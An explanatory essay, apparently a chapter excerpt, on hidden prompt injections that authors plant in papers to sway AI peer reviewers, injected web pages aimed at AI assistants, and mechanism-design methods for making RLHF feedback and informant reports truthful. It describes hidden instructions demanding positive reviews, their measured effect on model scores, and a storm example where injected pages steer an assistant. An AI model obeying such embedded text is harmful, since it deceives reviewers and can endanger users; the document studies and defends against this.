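In peer review, researchers submit a paper to a conference or journal, and other researchers judge it. Authors have a clear stake in the judgment because their careers depend on it. AI conferences now receive so many papers (over 21,000 for NeurIPS in 2025) that reviewers are scarce, and some reviewers use a language model for part of the work.

In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had put instructions to such models in their manuscripts, in text that human readers could not see. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance and two did both. The other three listed strengths the review should praise and trivial weaknesses it could mention. Many used identical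 wording, which suggests that authors copied from each other.

Eighteen is a minimum because Lin could search only public versions, and an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. He found no cases on four other preprint sites.

One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap would not need to help the author. An instruction to review a different paper would expose the reviewer just as well, but every instruction he found would benefit the paper if followed.

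### How much the instructions change scores

The effect depends heavily on the model. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference. He left the papers unchanged, added a sentence calling the paper really good and asking for high scores, or added one criticizing it and asking for low scores. The table shows how often four of the models gave a rating of borderline accept or better. Human reviewers did so 43% of the time.

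| Model | No instruction | Favourable instruction | Unfavourable instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The favourable instruction could hardly raise the acceptance rates of Gemini and Mistral, because both models already approved nearly every paper. The unfavourable instruction is better evidence that such text can control the reviews, since it reduced both models' approvals to zero. Llama barely reacted, but in 56% of its reviews it gave scores that aren't on the conference's scale. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate.

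The high starting scores may explain why a smaller test found no clear effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested instructions taken from real manuscripts on two rejected papers. The model mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to, and it would have given a positive review anyway. Lin also found that hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism, so a reviewer's own prompt can offer some protection.

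Newer models can be much less vulnerable. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers, using an instruction that looked like ordinary text to a human reader. On papers from one conference, the instruction raised scores that had been below 8 out of 10 in 96% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and in 9.5% with GPT-5.4. An author whose paper is likely to be rejected may still find a roughly one-in-ten chance of a higher score attractive.

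### The conferences' response

According to Li and colleagues, by 2026 the ICLR conference classed hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct, and most conferences reject a paper outright if they find any. These rules are easy to apply because nobody has to assess the science. Lin recommends software that compares the text extracted from a file with the text visible on an image of the page. Any substantial difference shows that the file contains text a human reader would not see. A reviewer's software could also read only the image. In Keuper's tests, hidden text reached the model through tools that read the file directly but not through tools that read only the image.

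Both checks take little computing time and no expert judgement. They would not catch a visible instruction, but human reviewers who read the paper can notice one.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML, a large AI conference, caught reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. They hid an instruction in every paper that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to use both by chance, and someone checked every match by hand. They caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The conference deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers.

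The true number of violations was probably higher, because the trap was easy to avoid and had been public knowledge for most of the review period. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the organisers' instruction more than 80% of the time, which shows that models were still acting on text that the reviewer could not see and had not written. They might obey an author's demand for praise less often, since that would distort the review more than including two odd phrases.

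A model that refused to follow any hidden instructions would protect reviews from authors' hidden instructions, but it would also disable the organisers' trap. ICML could accept that loss if the refusals made AI-written reviews safer, but it would then need another way to enforce its ban. Agarwal and colleagues did not rely on general detectors of AI writing, which can mistake human prose for a model's.

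Other organisers have given AI an official role. Since its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has provided an AI review of each paper alongside the human reviews. The AI review contains no score, and people make the final decision, so authors have less to gain by manipulating it. A hidden instruction could still soften its criticism.

### Papers that mislead without giving orders

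Even if AI reviewers ignored every hidden instruction, authors could still mislead them. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which an author asks a language model to rewrite a paper and submits the result. A single rewrite was enough to raise AI reviewers' scores. The rewritten paper contains no hidden text, so a filter for hidden instructions would not catch it. The practice broke no conference's rules, and authors may openly say that they used AI to improve their writing.

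Laundering need not involve a false claim either. If the rewrite makes a sound paper clearer, a somewhat higher score may be fair, but the score is misleading when an AI reviewer treats better prose as evidence of better research. An organiser could measure this effect by submitting the same results in several styles and comparing the scores, which would require a few extra reviews per test paper.

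False results take much more work to detect. The ICLR rules for 2026 forbid false or misleading claims and invented data, whether or not the author used AI, but someone still has to find them. A reviewer needs only minutes to check a calculation or confirm that a cited paper exists, but repeating an experiment may take weeks and a lot of computing power, so a conference can do it for only a few papers. An AI reviewer that can run the authors' code would reduce the work, but the code and data would still come from the authors.

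### Web pages written for AI assistants

Search engines used to limit the damage a misleading page could do by listing it among other pages, so the user could compare them. An AI assistant combines several pages into one answer, so a single page can influence all of it. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) argue in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* that this gives authors reason to write differently, because their income now depends on how an assistant presents their work.

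In one example, a user asks what to do in Paris today. Three sources report a dangerous storm and advise people to stay indoors. Two others promote a new outdoor amusement park and contain instructions for language models to highlight it and suppress everything else. An assistant that follows those instructions could send the user out into the storm.

The method in this invented example also works on real systems. Lin recounts that in March 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on personal web pages could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot generate false information. Jiang and colleagues cite later research in which writing pages carefully made their content more visible in AI-powered search. A demonstration of this kind shows that an attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. The success rates from peer review don't carry over to AI assistants, because a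 reviewer's model reads one paper whose author controls every word, while an assistant usually also reads pages by other people.

Even a low success rate could make the attack worthwhile. As a made-up example, suppose a company spends $500 on a page about its toasters, and an assistant answers 100,000 questions about toasters in a year. If the page changes 1% of the answers, and 5% of the people who receive them buy a toaster that earns the company $20, the page brings in $1,000. If better checks cut the success rate to 0.4%, it brings in $400, less than it cost. A check can thus discourage manipulation without stopping every attempt.

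In the Paris example, an assistant that refused the instructions would still have two pages recommending the park. Neither page has to contain a lie, since the park may be open on most days and the pages may be out of date. To give safe advice, the assistant would have to check the dates and look up the national weather service's forecast. That takes one more search and perhaps a few seconds, which is worth it when an error could hurt someone.

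For many commercial questions, no such authority exists. Nobody publishes an official ranking of toasters, for example, and the people who write most about them often sell them or earn a commission on sales. An assistant could look for tests by organisations that take no money from manufacturers, but these may cover few models or charge for access. It could also count how many pages agree, but one company can easily publish ten pages under different names. Jiang and colleagues propose scoring sources against one another and leaving out those that score badly, which helps only if enough of the other sources are independent and well informed.

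## Can feedback be combined so that misreporting does not pay?

A developer can combine feedback using a rule under which no rater, acting alone, can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Economists call such a rule strategyproof. It could deter even the shopkeeper who lies only about the shop, whom filters for careless raters miss. But such a rule usually has to ignore how strongly people feel.

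### The mean and the median

Suppose five raters want the length of a chatbot's answers to be 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they all report honestly and the developer uses the mean, the result is 5. The rater who wants 8 can raise the mean to 5.4 by reporting 10.

If the developer uses the median (the middle report), the result is also 5, but it stays at 5 when the rater who wants 8 reports 10. That rater can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which takes it further from 8. Likewise, the rater who wants 2 can only push the median up. The rater who wants 5 already gets 5, so nobody gains by lying.

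This works if each rater has one favourite length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it. A rater who liked very long and very short answers but hated medium ones might still gain by lying.

The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far the other reports are from it. If three raters want 5 and two want 10, the mean is 7 and the median is 5. The median would still be 5 if those two wanted 100. A rule that took that distance into account would give people a reason to overstate it.

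### Why ordinary training invites false votes

Chatbot answers differ in more ways than length. Raters usually compare two answers at a time, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons ranks answers roughly as a voting rule called the Borda count does. The Borda count ranks answers by the chance that a random rater prefers each one to a random alternative. The two rankings match exactly only with unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

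The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose three raters compare four answers. Two prefer them in the order A, B, C, D, and the third in the order B, A, C, D. Each rater compares each answer with the other three, so each answer is in nine comparisons. If all three report honestly, A wins eight and B wins seven, so A comes first. But the third rater can falsely report preferring C and D to A. A then wins only six comparisons, and B comes first with seven.

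No voting rule can prevent misreporting in general. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) counts the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem among the basic limits of the field. The theorem covers rules that involve no chance and let voters rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win, every such rule is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides. The theorem does not apply to the median because that rule allows only some kinds of preference.

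### How one rater can mislead a model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to training AI models. Each of k raters compares n pairs of answers that the developer chose beforehand. A rater values an answer by adding up its known features, using personal weights. Raters choose with some randomness, but more consistently when their preference is stronger. A dishonest rater chooses as if their weights were different. The developer wants the model that gives the raters the most total value, which economists call social welfare.

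The researchers examined two existing methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and found that neither is strategyproof. One of their examples has two features, say humour and thoroughness. Rater 1 cares only about humour and rater 2 only about thoroughness.

| | Humour | Thoroughness | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
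| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer picks A. But rater 1 can pretend to dislike thoroughness as much as they like humour. A then appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, so its total drops to 0.5 and the developer picks B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

Under one of these methods, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value. A simplified version of the proof uses ten raters. Nine care about accuracy, each with a weight of one ninth, and the tenth cares only about humour. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for humour and 1 for emojis, which nobody cares about. Honest reports give A a total of 0.99 and B a total of 0.01. If the tenth rater claims to care only about emojis, with a weight of 1, B appears to be worth 1 and wins. The true total value falls from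 0.99 to 0.01, and the rater who lied gains only 0.01.

The lie works because the other nine care so little that one rater with the strongest preference the method allows can outweigh them all. If they had cared twice as much, it would have failed. The proof therefore shows how bad the damage can get, but not how often it would happen with real raters.

### The price of ruling out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that ruling out manipulation completely can reduce welfare just as much. With k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than about 1/k of the attainable welfare.

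The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. For any election with k voters, it replaces each candidate with an answer and each voter with a rater who values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. The model is trained on the raters' reports, and the candidate matching the model's answer wins. If no rater can gain by misreporting, no voter can either. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the voting rule must then be a dictatorship or allow only two candidates to ever win.

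A rule with only two possible winners fails when everyone's first and second choices are both among the other candidates, because it then delivers almost nothing. A dictatorship fails when the dictator's favourite is worthless to everyone else. With ten raters, the worst case looks like this:

| | Value to the dictator | Value to each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
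| Everyone else's favourite | 0.99 | 1 | 9.99 |

The dictator gives up a total of 9.99 to gain 0.01, and the group gets about 10% of what it could have had.

Choosing the dictator at random would help in this case, because the draw would usually pick one of the other nine. But suppose all ten raters have different favourites and share a second choice that each values at 0.99, for a total of 9.9. Whoever wins the draw picks their own favourite, which is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, so the group again gets about 10% of that total. The researchers use a later version of the theorem that covers rules involving chance to show that no strategyproof lottery avoids this.

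Raters who mostly agree would lose far less, because any one of them would choose well for the others. The 1/k limit matters to a developer who wants a guarantee that holds whatever the raters prefer.

### A median for every feature

To get a better guarantee, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use medians. Their algorithm first estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error, from that rater's own comparisons. It then takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each possible model using the medians least favourable to it that still fit the data, and picks the highest scorer. The emoji trick fails because nine of the ten raters give emojis a weight of zero, so the median is zero.

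The algorithm depends on the assumption that the model can vary each feature independently of the others, so that the attainable combinations fill a box. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of those with a negative one. In effect, the raters hold a separate majority vote on each feature. A rater who likes humour but is in the minority can't change the result by exaggerating how much they like it, because their vote already counts in favour.

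Real features often conflict. An answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible, so the developer has to decide how much detail to give up for a shorter answer. The size of the weights then matters again, and a rater who wants short answers could gain by pretending to hate detail.

Even if the assumption holds, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof: a rater can gain at most a small amount, ε, by lying. The developer sees noisy choices instead of the weights themselves, and may mistake a mild liking for a mild dislike. A rater can reduce that risk by exaggerating. The limit ε is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover every feature well, because a lie could push the model in any direction.

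The upper bound on welfare loss has two terms, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. Paid raters working through a fixed list could do that, but most chatbot users give feedback only occasionally. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses the questions, whereas chatbot users choose their own, as the attacker did in the experiments by Hilel's team.

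The claim that more raters bring the model close to the best one also depends on tastes being spread fairly evenly around the average. Suppose six in ten raters mildly dislike jokes, with a weight of −1, and four in ten love them, with a weight of 5. The average weight is 1.4, so jokes would increase total welfare. But the median is −1, and adding more raters with the same mix of tastes doesn't change it.

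### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without ignoring how strongly people feel. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments charge each participant for the loss their report causes the others. A participant pays nothing unless their report changes the decision, in which case they pay the difference between what the others would have had without the report and what the others get with it.

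In the example of humour and thoroughness, rater 2 would choose A if deciding alone, and would get 0.5. If rater 1 is honest, the developer still picks A, so rater 1 pays nothing and keeps a benefit of 0.5. If rater 1 lies, the developer picks B and rater 2 gets nothing. Rater 1 then gets 0.75 but pays the 0.5 that rater 2 lost, and is left with 0.25.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts these payments to groups that share one model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its preferences and its number of members. The paper proves that without payments a group can usually gain by lying about its preferences, for example by understating how much it likes its least favourite answers. With payments, no group can do better than by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly.

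One test used versions of the small language model Llama 2 and two simulated groups, one of which wanted harmless answers and the other funny ones. A group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other group when there were no payments, but honest reporting was best in every case with payments. The same held in a second test, in which one group wanted good summaries and the other wanted faithful ones.

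Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation. The provider must train the model again without each group's reports to find out what the other groups would have had without it, so ten groups require eleven training runs, including the main one. Sun and colleagues suggest using partly trained models saved during the main run, which adds almost no computation but weakens the guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider may sometimes have to pay a group instead of charging it.

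A hospital might accept a bill that depends on its influence, but chatbot users are unlikely to pay to click a thumbs-down button. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think they are often impractical. Payments also measure strength of feeling in money, which favours richer groups.

### Weighting raters by their record

When the developer can check answers later, it can reward accuracy instead of combining preferences. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation company that asks drivers how likely a road is to be congested. After data from road sensors arrive, the company reduces each driver's weight in proportion to the square of their error, so the most accurate drivers keep the most influence.

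Under this rule, drivers keep the most weight on average by reporting the probability they really believe. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. The median would do badly here because it never gives full weight to a driver who is always right when most are wrong. The method also tolerates some errors in the later check. If the check is wrong at most 5% of the time, a driver's best false report differs from the truth by at most five percentage points.

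But Hao and Duan assume that workers care only about their weight or pay, not about what the company does with the answer. A driver who wants less traffic outside their house might report a false jam there even if it lowered their weight. The method also doesn't work for judgments of tone or tact, because no sensor will later reveal the right answer.

### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid both payments and later checks by treating a model as a long series of choices between two answers. They summarise the model by its "impact", a list of how much more of each feature its choices deliver than random choices would. They assume that a person's benefit from the model is a weighted sum of these amounts, and that the developer knows which features matter and roughly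 which questions users will ask.

Under these assumptions, the developer can hold a separate vote on every question. This is strategyproof because a person's vote can only push the model towards the answer they voted for, and the benefits from different questions add up. The developer can also let a randomly chosen person decide each question. If seven in ten people prefer one answer, the model gives that answer 70% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the average effect of such a lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

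Drawing one person at random to choose the answer gives each of k people a 1/k chance of getting their favourite. If nobody's welfare can fall below zero, this guarantees at least 1/k of the attainable welfare. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a model that chooses at random, so it can be negative, and they prove that the worst-case loss then has no limit. Suppose nine people each prefer one answer by 1 point, and a tenth prefers the other by 10 points. The second answer is better overall, but the lottery picks the first answer 90% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

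The researchers found few such cases in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the lottery lost only a limited share of the attainable welfare. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were worse off than they would have been with random choices, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the rule that maximises total welfare. The comparison measures how much welfare the lottery loses when the recorded preferences are honest. It does not test whether people would try to manipulate the lottery.

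Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in the special case where raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model later faces. If raters choose with some randomness, a rater with a mild preference can gain by voting as consistently as one with a strong preference.

This is consistent with the Borda example, in which a rater gained by falsely choosing C and D over A, because the model there had to pick one winner from four answers. If it had to choose only between C and A, the false votes would sometimes make it give C, which the rater likes less than A. A chatbot that can write almost any answer is closer to the Borda example, so its developer can take little reassurance from the special case.

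### Raters who act together

The definition of a strategyproof rule covers one rater who lies while everyone else's reports stay the same, but not groups who lie together. Hao and Duan note that the median of a single quantity does resist groups. For example, if the raters who want 6 and 8 both report 10, the median is still 5.

Separate votes on several features are easier to manipulate, because raters can trade votes. Suppose three raters vote on three features. Each rater puts a weight of 1.5 on a different favourite and −1 on the other two. A feature is set to 1 if it wins its vote and −1 if it loses, and a rater's total is the sum of each weight times that feature's setting. If they vote honestly, every feature loses by two votes to one and each rater's total is 0.5. But if raters 1 and 2 agree to vote for each other's favourite, both favourites win. Those two raters then get 1.5 each,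 while rater 3 drops to −3.5 and the group's total falls from 1.5 to −0.5.

Each rater would do even better by breaking the promise while the other kept it. Keeping ratings secret therefore makes such deals fragile, unless the raters trust each other or can prove what ratings they gave. An and Du list resistance to realistic coalitions as one of the field's open problems.

### One person with many accounts

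A rater can manipulate the median more easily with fake accounts than by exaggerating. If the rater who wants 8 opens two extra accounts and reports 8 from all three, the seven reports are 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8 and 8, and the median rises to 6. With four extra accounts, the median reaches 8, while the mean of the same nine reports is only 6.3.

A lottery among accounts has the same weakness, because someone who controls five of nine accounts will decide 56% of the questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in ordinary RLHF, people's influence already depends on who enters the pool of raters.

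VCG payments don't solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues' payments make it unprofitable for a group to overstate its size in a single report, but the group can still profit by splitting itself into several participants. In the example of humour and thoroughness, suppose rater 1 opens a second account and tells the same lie from both. Either account alone would make the developer choose B, so removing the other wouldn't change the decision. Neither account therefore has to pay, and rater 1 gets 0.75.

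In Hao and Duan's system, every original worker starts with the same weight, which can only fall. If newcomers also started with full weight, a worker with a bad record could regain it by opening a new account. The company could give newcomers less weight, and Hao and Duan prove that an accurate newcomer would still overtake a less accurate worker eventually. But a patient attacker could build up accurate records on several accounts before using them to lie.

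### Raters who misjudge their own interest

A strategyproof rule gives people a reason to report what they prefer, but they may not have a clear preference, or may prefer something that harms them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters make up an opinion on the spot or interpret the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

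These changes show that the result can depend heavily on whose answers the developer treats as real preferences, which it has to decide before applying any voting rule. The remaining raters were not necessarily right, since people can be consistently wrong.

Flattery poses a similar problem. If most users prefer flattering answers at the time they rate them, the median favours flattery even when everyone reports honestly.

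## Can agreement between informants show who is truthful?

Agreement between informants is good evidence when little besides the truth could make them agree, but poor evidence when they have talked to each other, rely on the same source or share a prejudice. An overseer that cannot check the facts can still pay or score informants by comparing their reports. Researchers now use such methods on language models and web pages. These methods can make honesty the best choice for an informant who acts alone, but informants who coordinate their answers can often defeat the methods.

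### Two reports about the same person

In the district with 1,000 residents, one report raised the chance that a resident was helping the rebels from 2% to 23%. Suppose the soldiers ask two neighbours about every resident. As before, each neighbour reports a guilty resident 30% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time. If the neighbours' reports are independent, both will name an average of 1.8 of the 20 guilty residents, but only 0.4 of the 980 innocent ones. So about 82% of the people named by both neighbours are guilty.

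The initial odds are 1 to 49, and each independent report multiplies them by 15. After one report the odds are 15 to 49, and after two they are 225 to 49.

Suppose that half of all false accusers bring a relative to repeat the charge. One neighbour's reports name 19.6 innocent people, so 9.8 of them have two accusers. Leaving coincidences aside, the share of guilty people among those reported twice falls to about 16%, below the 23% for a single report. Soldiers who insisted on two accusers would do worse than soldiers who acted on one, because they would discard most true accusations and only half of the false ones.

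If honest accusers brought relatives just as often, the share would be about 28%, only slightly better than for a single report, because the relatives know only what the first accuser told them.

The soldiers therefore need to find out how each informant knows. They could question the two separately and ask what each saw, when, and who else was there. Kitson's use of several hooded informers in Kenya made sense only if each man recognised the rebels from his own experience. But separate questioning can't correct a mistake that honest people share. Two neighbours may see a man carrying a sack into the hills at night and both wrongly conclude that he is feeding the rebels.

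### When severe punishment makes accusers less credible

Witnesses who never speak to each other can still influence each other, because each has to guess what the other will say. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows that this can make two accusations almost worthless as evidence when the punishment is severe.

Their model applies to a manager who can mistreat one, both or neither of two employees. Each employee knows only whether they were mistreated themselves, and decides whether to accuse the manager, who will retaliate if the accusation fails. Each may also privately like or dislike the manager. A judge convicts if the probability that the manager mistreated at least one employee exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95%.

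If the manager would lose far more from a conviction than they would gain from an offence, then in equilibrium the judge convicts only when both employees accuse the manager. If the judge sometimes convicted on one accusation, two would make conviction certain, and the manager would never risk an offence. But a judge who knew that would have no reason to believe any accusation. The manager can mistreat one employee at fairly low risk, but mistreating both would make two accusations much more likely, so the manager commits at most one offence.

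An employee who has been mistreated can infer that the colleague was probably spared and will probably keep quiet, so an accusation is likely to fail and bring retaliation. An employee who has a grudge but was not mistreated can infer that the colleague may well be a victim, so a false accusation has a better chance of succeeding. This reasoning discourages true accusations and encourages false ones. As the punishment becomes more severe, victims and non-victims become almost equally likely to accuse. The judge can then learn almost nothing even from two accusations, and the probability that the manager offends approaches the judge's threshold of 95%.

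With only one employee, the model gives the opposite result. A more severe punishment makes the accusation more informative and offences rarer. The judge convicts on an accusation less often, so accusing becomes riskier, and victims are much more likely than non-victims to think the risk is worth taking.

The problem with two employees arises because the judge adds their accusations together. If the judge instead assesses each employee's charge separately, and convicts only if at least one charge passes the threshold on its own, the manager's decision whether to mistreat one employee no longer depends on the decision about the other. The accusations become informative again and offences become rare.

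An overseer may find it hard to keep to this rule. Pei and Strulovici give the example of a defendant who is 49.5% likely to have harmed each of two people, but certainly did not harm both. The defendant is 99% likely to have harmed one of them, yet goes free if each charge has to be more likely than not. Someone who is 51% likely to have committed a single offence is convicted. An employer that is unwilling to keep on someone like the first defendant may do better to reduce the punishment. For some intermediate punishments, one accusation can be enough to convict. A manager then mistreats both employees or neither, so a victim can expect the other's support. Fewer managers offend, but those who do commit more offences.

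Requiring two accusers can still be the better rule. In a revised version of the paper, Pei and Strulovici (2021) look for the rule that leads to the fewest offences when wrongful convictions must stay below a set share of all convictions. If that limit is 10% and the punishment is severe, requiring both accusers leads to about 0.9 offences per manager. Making the chance of conviction proportional to the number of accusations is better only if victims are more than roughly 5.5 times as likely to accuse as non-victims. If they are ten times as likely, the proportional rule reduces the expected number of offences to about 0.7. Where false accusations are common, the two-accuser rule is better because it stops managers from offending twice, but it convicts innocent managers almost as often as guilty ones.

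These results are theoretical, and they depend on each witness seeing a different act. Two villagers who watch the same man deliver food to the rebels have no reason to expect their accounts to conflict.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

An overseer that will eventually learn the facts can pay informants for accuracy, but it has to choose the payment formula carefully. Suppose a villager thinks there is a 70% chance that rebels will use a road tonight. Soldiers ask the villager for a probability p and promise to pay p if the rebels come and 1 − p if they don't. The villager can expect 0.58 for answering honestly but 0.70 for claiming to be certain, so the formula rewards exaggeration.

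Now suppose the soldiers pay 1 − (1 − p)² if the rebels come and 1 − p² if they don't. Reporting 70% earns 0.79 on average, more than any other report, while claiming certainty still earns 0.70. Statisticians call a formula a strictly proper scoring rule if people get their highest expected score only by reporting what they believe. Another example is the logarithmic rule, under which the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The navigation company that reduced drivers' influence according to their squared errors was using the same principle.

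A scoring rule of this kind needs an outcome to compare the forecast with. The soldiers can watch the road, but they may never learn whether a particular villager helped the rebels.

### Paying informants to agree

When the overseer has no outcome to check reports against, it could compare the reports with each other. Suppose it asks two informants whether a suspect is guilty and pays each of them 1 if they agree. Guilt and innocence are equally likely, and each informant sees the truth with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Two honest informants agree if both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), so each earns 0.68 on average. If one is honest and the other reports the opposite of what they saw, each earns 0.32 on average.

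An informant therefore earns 0.36 more by telling the truth than by lying, but will still lie if a false report is worth more than 0.36 to them in other ways. Paying 10 instead of 1 would raise that limit to 3.6, if the overseer can afford it. But a family that wants a neighbour's field may value it far more than any payment the soldiers can offer.

A larger payment also makes collusion more tempting. If both informants always say "guilty", whatever they saw, they always agree and each earns 1. Honest informants earn less on average because they sometimes make mistakes and disagree.

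The scheme can fail even when informants have no stake in the decision and don't collude. Suppose only 2% of suspects are guilty. An informant who sees signs of guilt knows that the signs could be misleading and that the other informant will say "guilty" only about 25% of the time. Saying "innocent" earns about 0.75 on average, so an informant who cares only about the payment will say "innocent" despite the signs of guilt.

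### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solves this last problem with a method called peer prediction. The overseer uses each informant's report to forecast what another informant will say, then pays the first informant according to how accurate the forecast was.

In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of having a good experience. If the website paid buyers for matching the next buyer's report, this buyer would do best to falsely report a good experience.

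Under peer prediction, the website calculates the forecast itself. It gives the next buyer a 54% chance of reporting a good experience if the current buyer reports a bad one, and a 71% chance if the current buyer reports a good one. It then uses the logarithmic rule to score that forecast against the next buyer's report. A buyer who had a bad experience can expect a score of −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one. The buyer only needs to trust that the website does this arithmetic properly and that the next buyer will be honest. The website can add a fixed amount so that nobody has to pay, and it can increase the reward per point to make buyers examine the product more carefully.

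The difference between the two scores is less than a tenth of a point, so the website would have to pay well over $100 per point to outweigh a $10 stake in a false review. It would also have to know in advance how common good products are and how often buyers misjudge them, because the forecasts depend on both.

Collusion remains a problem. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but the game can have other equilibria. If every buyer in their example always reports a good experience, the website always forecasts a 71% chance that another buyer's report will be good, and it always is, so each buyer scores −0.34. Honest buyers average −0.63, so buyers would earn more if they agreed to praise everything, and none would gain by being the only honest one.

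### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the overseer to know how common each answer is. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then scores:

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

If 30% of officials admit to taking a bribe but the geometric mean of everyone's predictions is 15%, "yes" scores ln 2, or 0.69. People receive a second score for the accuracy of their predictions.

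The method relies on people's own experience affecting what they expect of others. An official who has taken a bribe has some evidence that bribery is common, and honest officials lack that evidence. The bribe-taker should therefore expect the others to underestimate how many people will say "yes", so the true answer, "yes", is the one most likely to score well.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test of this reasoning. Researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to know the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. The questions suited the method because the participants had no stake in whether a brand existed.

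A secret agreement can make the method score liars above honest informants. Suppose 40 of 100 villagers agree to falsely call a man a rebel, and each correctly predicts that 40% will do so. The other 60 don't know about the plan, deny the charge and expect only 5% to make it. The average prediction for the accusation is then about 11%, so the accusation scores 1.25 and the denial −0.28. The rule was designed to detect private knowledge, but the private knowledge in this case is knowledge of the plot. It also makes the liars' predictions more accurate.

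### Training language models without an answer key

The same approach could help developers whose models have information that the people or programs judging them lack. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted peer prediction to train and evaluate language models without giving the scoring system the correct answers.

Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely it is that model B would give the answer it gave, first without seeing model A's answer and then after reading it. Model A's score is:

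ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

If reading A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, A scores ln 4, or 1.39. If it instead lowers the estimate to 5%, A scores −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models. Qiu and colleagues expect informative answers to score well because someone who has solved a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who got it wrong can't easily predict the right answer.

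They prove that honest answers are an equilibrium if all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. Models that always gave one fixed answer would gain nothing, because an expert who already expects that answer learns nothing from seeing it. They also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, provided that the groups of models and experts are large and come from the same population.

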